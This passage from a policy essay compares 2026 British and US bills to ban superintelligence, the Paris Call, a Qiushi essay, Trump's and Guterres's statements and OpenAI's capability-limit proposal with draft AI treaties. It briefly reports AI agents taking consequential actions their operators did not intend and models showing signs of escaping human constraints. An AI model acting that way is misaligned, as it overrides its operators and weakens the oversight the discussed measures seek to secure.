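The 2026 political initiative closest to the draft treaties is a British bill. Earlier, in January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a House of Lords debate by asking whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. In the debate, he thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

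The subject became more urgent over the summer. In a ministerial statement on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had all reported such incidents. The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

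The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it is able to “neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective” the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Like Article II of the MIRI draft, this definition depends on what a system could do to people, regardless of its size or test scores. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the destruction of its model.

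The draft would also require developers to take precautions against improving an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology, which it treats as precursors to superintelligence. If one of these skills improved materially, a court would presume that the developer had run a substantial risk of building superintelligence. This resembles MIRI's presumption clause, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer had acted recklessly.

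Automated AI research would be a crime in itself, which could affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The offence covers only AI that works with “material autonomy”, so a company could apparently keep using AI systems for research if a person approved their aims and methods before each important stage.

Under the draft bill, the home secretary could order an inspection on reasonable suspicion, without a council's approval. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the home secretary could also stop the work for up to six months at a time, much as the Conditional Treaty would pause a model after a finding. The bill provides for monitoring computing power but sets no limit in FLOP.

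Clause 32 would require the government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, enforcement, a procedure for new members and measures to persuade other states to join. It doesn't mention voting, duration or withdrawal, so diplomats would still have to settle the questions on which the draft treaties differ most.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* (Pinsent Masons) notes that bills from individual members very rarely pass. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a treaty. The government rejected the bill, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring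 narrower measures against threats to national security.

Parliament had set 13 November for the bill's second reading, normally the first debate on its principles. Five days later, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that a Plaid Cymru MP would open the first Commons debate on the subject, which suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill.

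The campaign extends to Canada. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who support binding limits on superintelligence, “up to a ban”, so some of them may want much less than a ban. ControlAI drafted the British bill, published the letter to Burnham and supported Lord Hunt. These events are therefore better evidence that one group lobbied successfully than that governments reached the same view independently.

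### A bill in the United States

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a similar bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The official summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system that meets either would be illegal.

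One definition covers AI that can “match or exceed human cognitive performance” across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to the 2023 Prohibition Treaty's low threshold for human-level AI than to superintelligence. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so on a literal reading, companies might have to delete products they already sell. The other definition covers AI able to “plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity”. It closely resembles MIRI's definition, but refers to disempowerment instead of destruction.

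The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency had clear rules and a working system for reviewing models. The summary gives no compute threshold for "advanced". The pause could end fairly soon if Congress funded the agency and officials worked quickly, whereas MIRI's halt would continue until researchers knew how to control superintelligence. The bill's ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Violators could face 20 years in prison. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which is similar to ControlAI's plan to dissolve offending firms.

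Under the bill, the United States would use international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The bill's summary does not mention China, whose consent MIRI considers essential. Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to progress because it conflicts with the agenda of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

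The administration has nevertheless acted against particular models. Miotti recounts that after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, an executive order set up voluntary government reviews of models before release. The administration then used export controls to bar foreigners from a reduced version, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models. The reviews resemble the Conditional Treaty's audits, except that the audits would be mandatory. These actions show that Washington can move quickly against an AI threat it recognises, but it was protecting American security from other people's use of a model, and it can do that without halting development.

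### What leaders and companies said in November 2026

On 9 November ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that they would share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing “where appropriate”. They did not agree on deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not, and neither did the United States or China, the two governments that would run MIRI's agreement.

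China's position may be changing. In the same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), knew of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but officials would find it easier to negotiate after the party's journal had described the danger.

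President Trump, by contrast, told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's “bad elements” needed careful management but that “we oppose any form of robust regulation”, Bloomberg reported (*Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026). The MIRI draft cannot take effect while this remains American policy, and a treaty without the United States would leave out many of the leading developers.

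Four days later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (November 2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Diplomats negotiated the Montreal Protocol faster than that, in about nine months, but they had already agreed on a framework convention in 1985 and did not have to worry about anything like secret training runs.

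On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called it “imperative to continue building smarter AI” but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that laboratories would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) says the first test would be whether developers could reliably monitor what a model was doing.

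OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because an algorithm that makes a model more capable would usually improve its score too. Scaling laws also make it possible to forecast the score before training.

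But Faisal reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from longer reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published figures on private code, so outsiders cannot check them. The company did not name a first limit, a timetable or an enforcer, or mention governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for legislation the same day, and Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. An agreement on that principle alone would resemble MIRI's Stage One.

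| Bill or statement | Nearest provision in the drafts | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| British bill | ControlAI's bans on precursors; MIRI's presumption clause | Applies to work in Britain; no compute cap |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | MIRI's definition of superintelligence; ControlAI's penalties | Pause ends once an agency has rules |
| British and Canadian lawmakers' campaign | No particular clause | Some supporters may not want a ban |
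| Paris Call | Conditional Treaty's audits; reports of danger under the 2023 Prohibition Treaty | No duty to pause |
| Qiushi essay | MIRI's preamble | Describes a danger without creating duties |
| Trump's statement | None | Opposes robust regulation |
| Guterres's call | The agency that parties to the 2023 Prohibition Treaty would negotiate | Manages risks instead of banning superintelligence |
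| OpenAI's proposal | Conditional Treaty's threshold and safety cases | An agreement among companies |

### Whether a ban is premature

Miotti argued for a treaty in the online magazine *Persuasion* in June 2026, saying that a ban is enforceable now because advanced AI depends on few suppliers and large data centres. The Federation of American Scientists, for instance, used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one such data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Within a few years, better algorithms and smaller chips might make such monitoring impossible.

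Some readers at Persuasion replied that superintelligence was still far away and that language models would never lead to it. If they are right, a ban is unnecessary for now. Another reader thought the right algorithm might need no more computing power than today's data centres already have, so nobody outside the building could tell what researchers were doing. In that case, a ban may be urgent and very hard to enforce. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to deal with this second possibility.

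LeCun's comparison with turbojet safety in 1920 is a better argument for waiting, because the first jet aircraft flew in 1939 and engineers could hardly have written useful safety rules two decades earlier. But AI is no longer at such an early stage. Narayan cites tests by the AI Security Institute showing that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or roughly a fivefold increase each year (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3). The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

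This makes waiting for more evidence riskier than it was when LeCun made the comparison, though it does not prove that present methods will lead to superintelligence. The objection is also a weak argument against chip tracking or a hotline, which impose little burden if the danger turns out to be distant.

Another reader asked where world leaders could realistically draw a line. The MIRI draft sets one at 10²⁴ FLOP, although the number is a guess. One commenter's worry is harder to answer, because preventing anyone from gaining ultimate power seems to require an institution that decides what counts as superintelligence and who has broken the rules, and that institution would itself be very powerful. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would hold this power.

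### Whether governments could agree

Miotti concedes there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation" but replies that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The nuclear record is weak evidence for a ban, because nine countries have built and kept nuclear weapons, and fear of retaliation probably explains much of their restraint.

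Miotti's better evidence is the range of people who have called for a prohibition, including Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But few of them hold office, and a treaty needs the support of people in government.

Supporters also argue that a ban is in every country's interest. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, says that no state benefits from a technology nobody can control. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further, predicting that any country that understood the threat would want to sign and help enforce the treaty. It notes that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build them, and a treaty on superintelligence has to stop countries from building it.

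The argument from shared interest works only if governments agree with the drafters about the danger. The essay in Qiushi suggests that some influential people in China take the danger seriously, but it does not show that Beijing would give up its AI projects or that Washington would trust it to do so.

The AI Futures Project considers a permanent ban unrealistic. Axios reported in July that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. A delay may be easier to accept because leaders would not have to give up the technology for good. They would still have to agree on limits and inspections to enforce the delay, and those are the hardest parts to negotiate.

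A crisis could change what is politically possible. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They had discussed a test ban for five years before they concluded it in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, which is a good reason to draft AI treaties before anyone is ready to sign them. But the Moscow talks succeeded partly because the negotiators avoided on-site inspections, and a halt on superintelligence would be very hard to verify without inspections.
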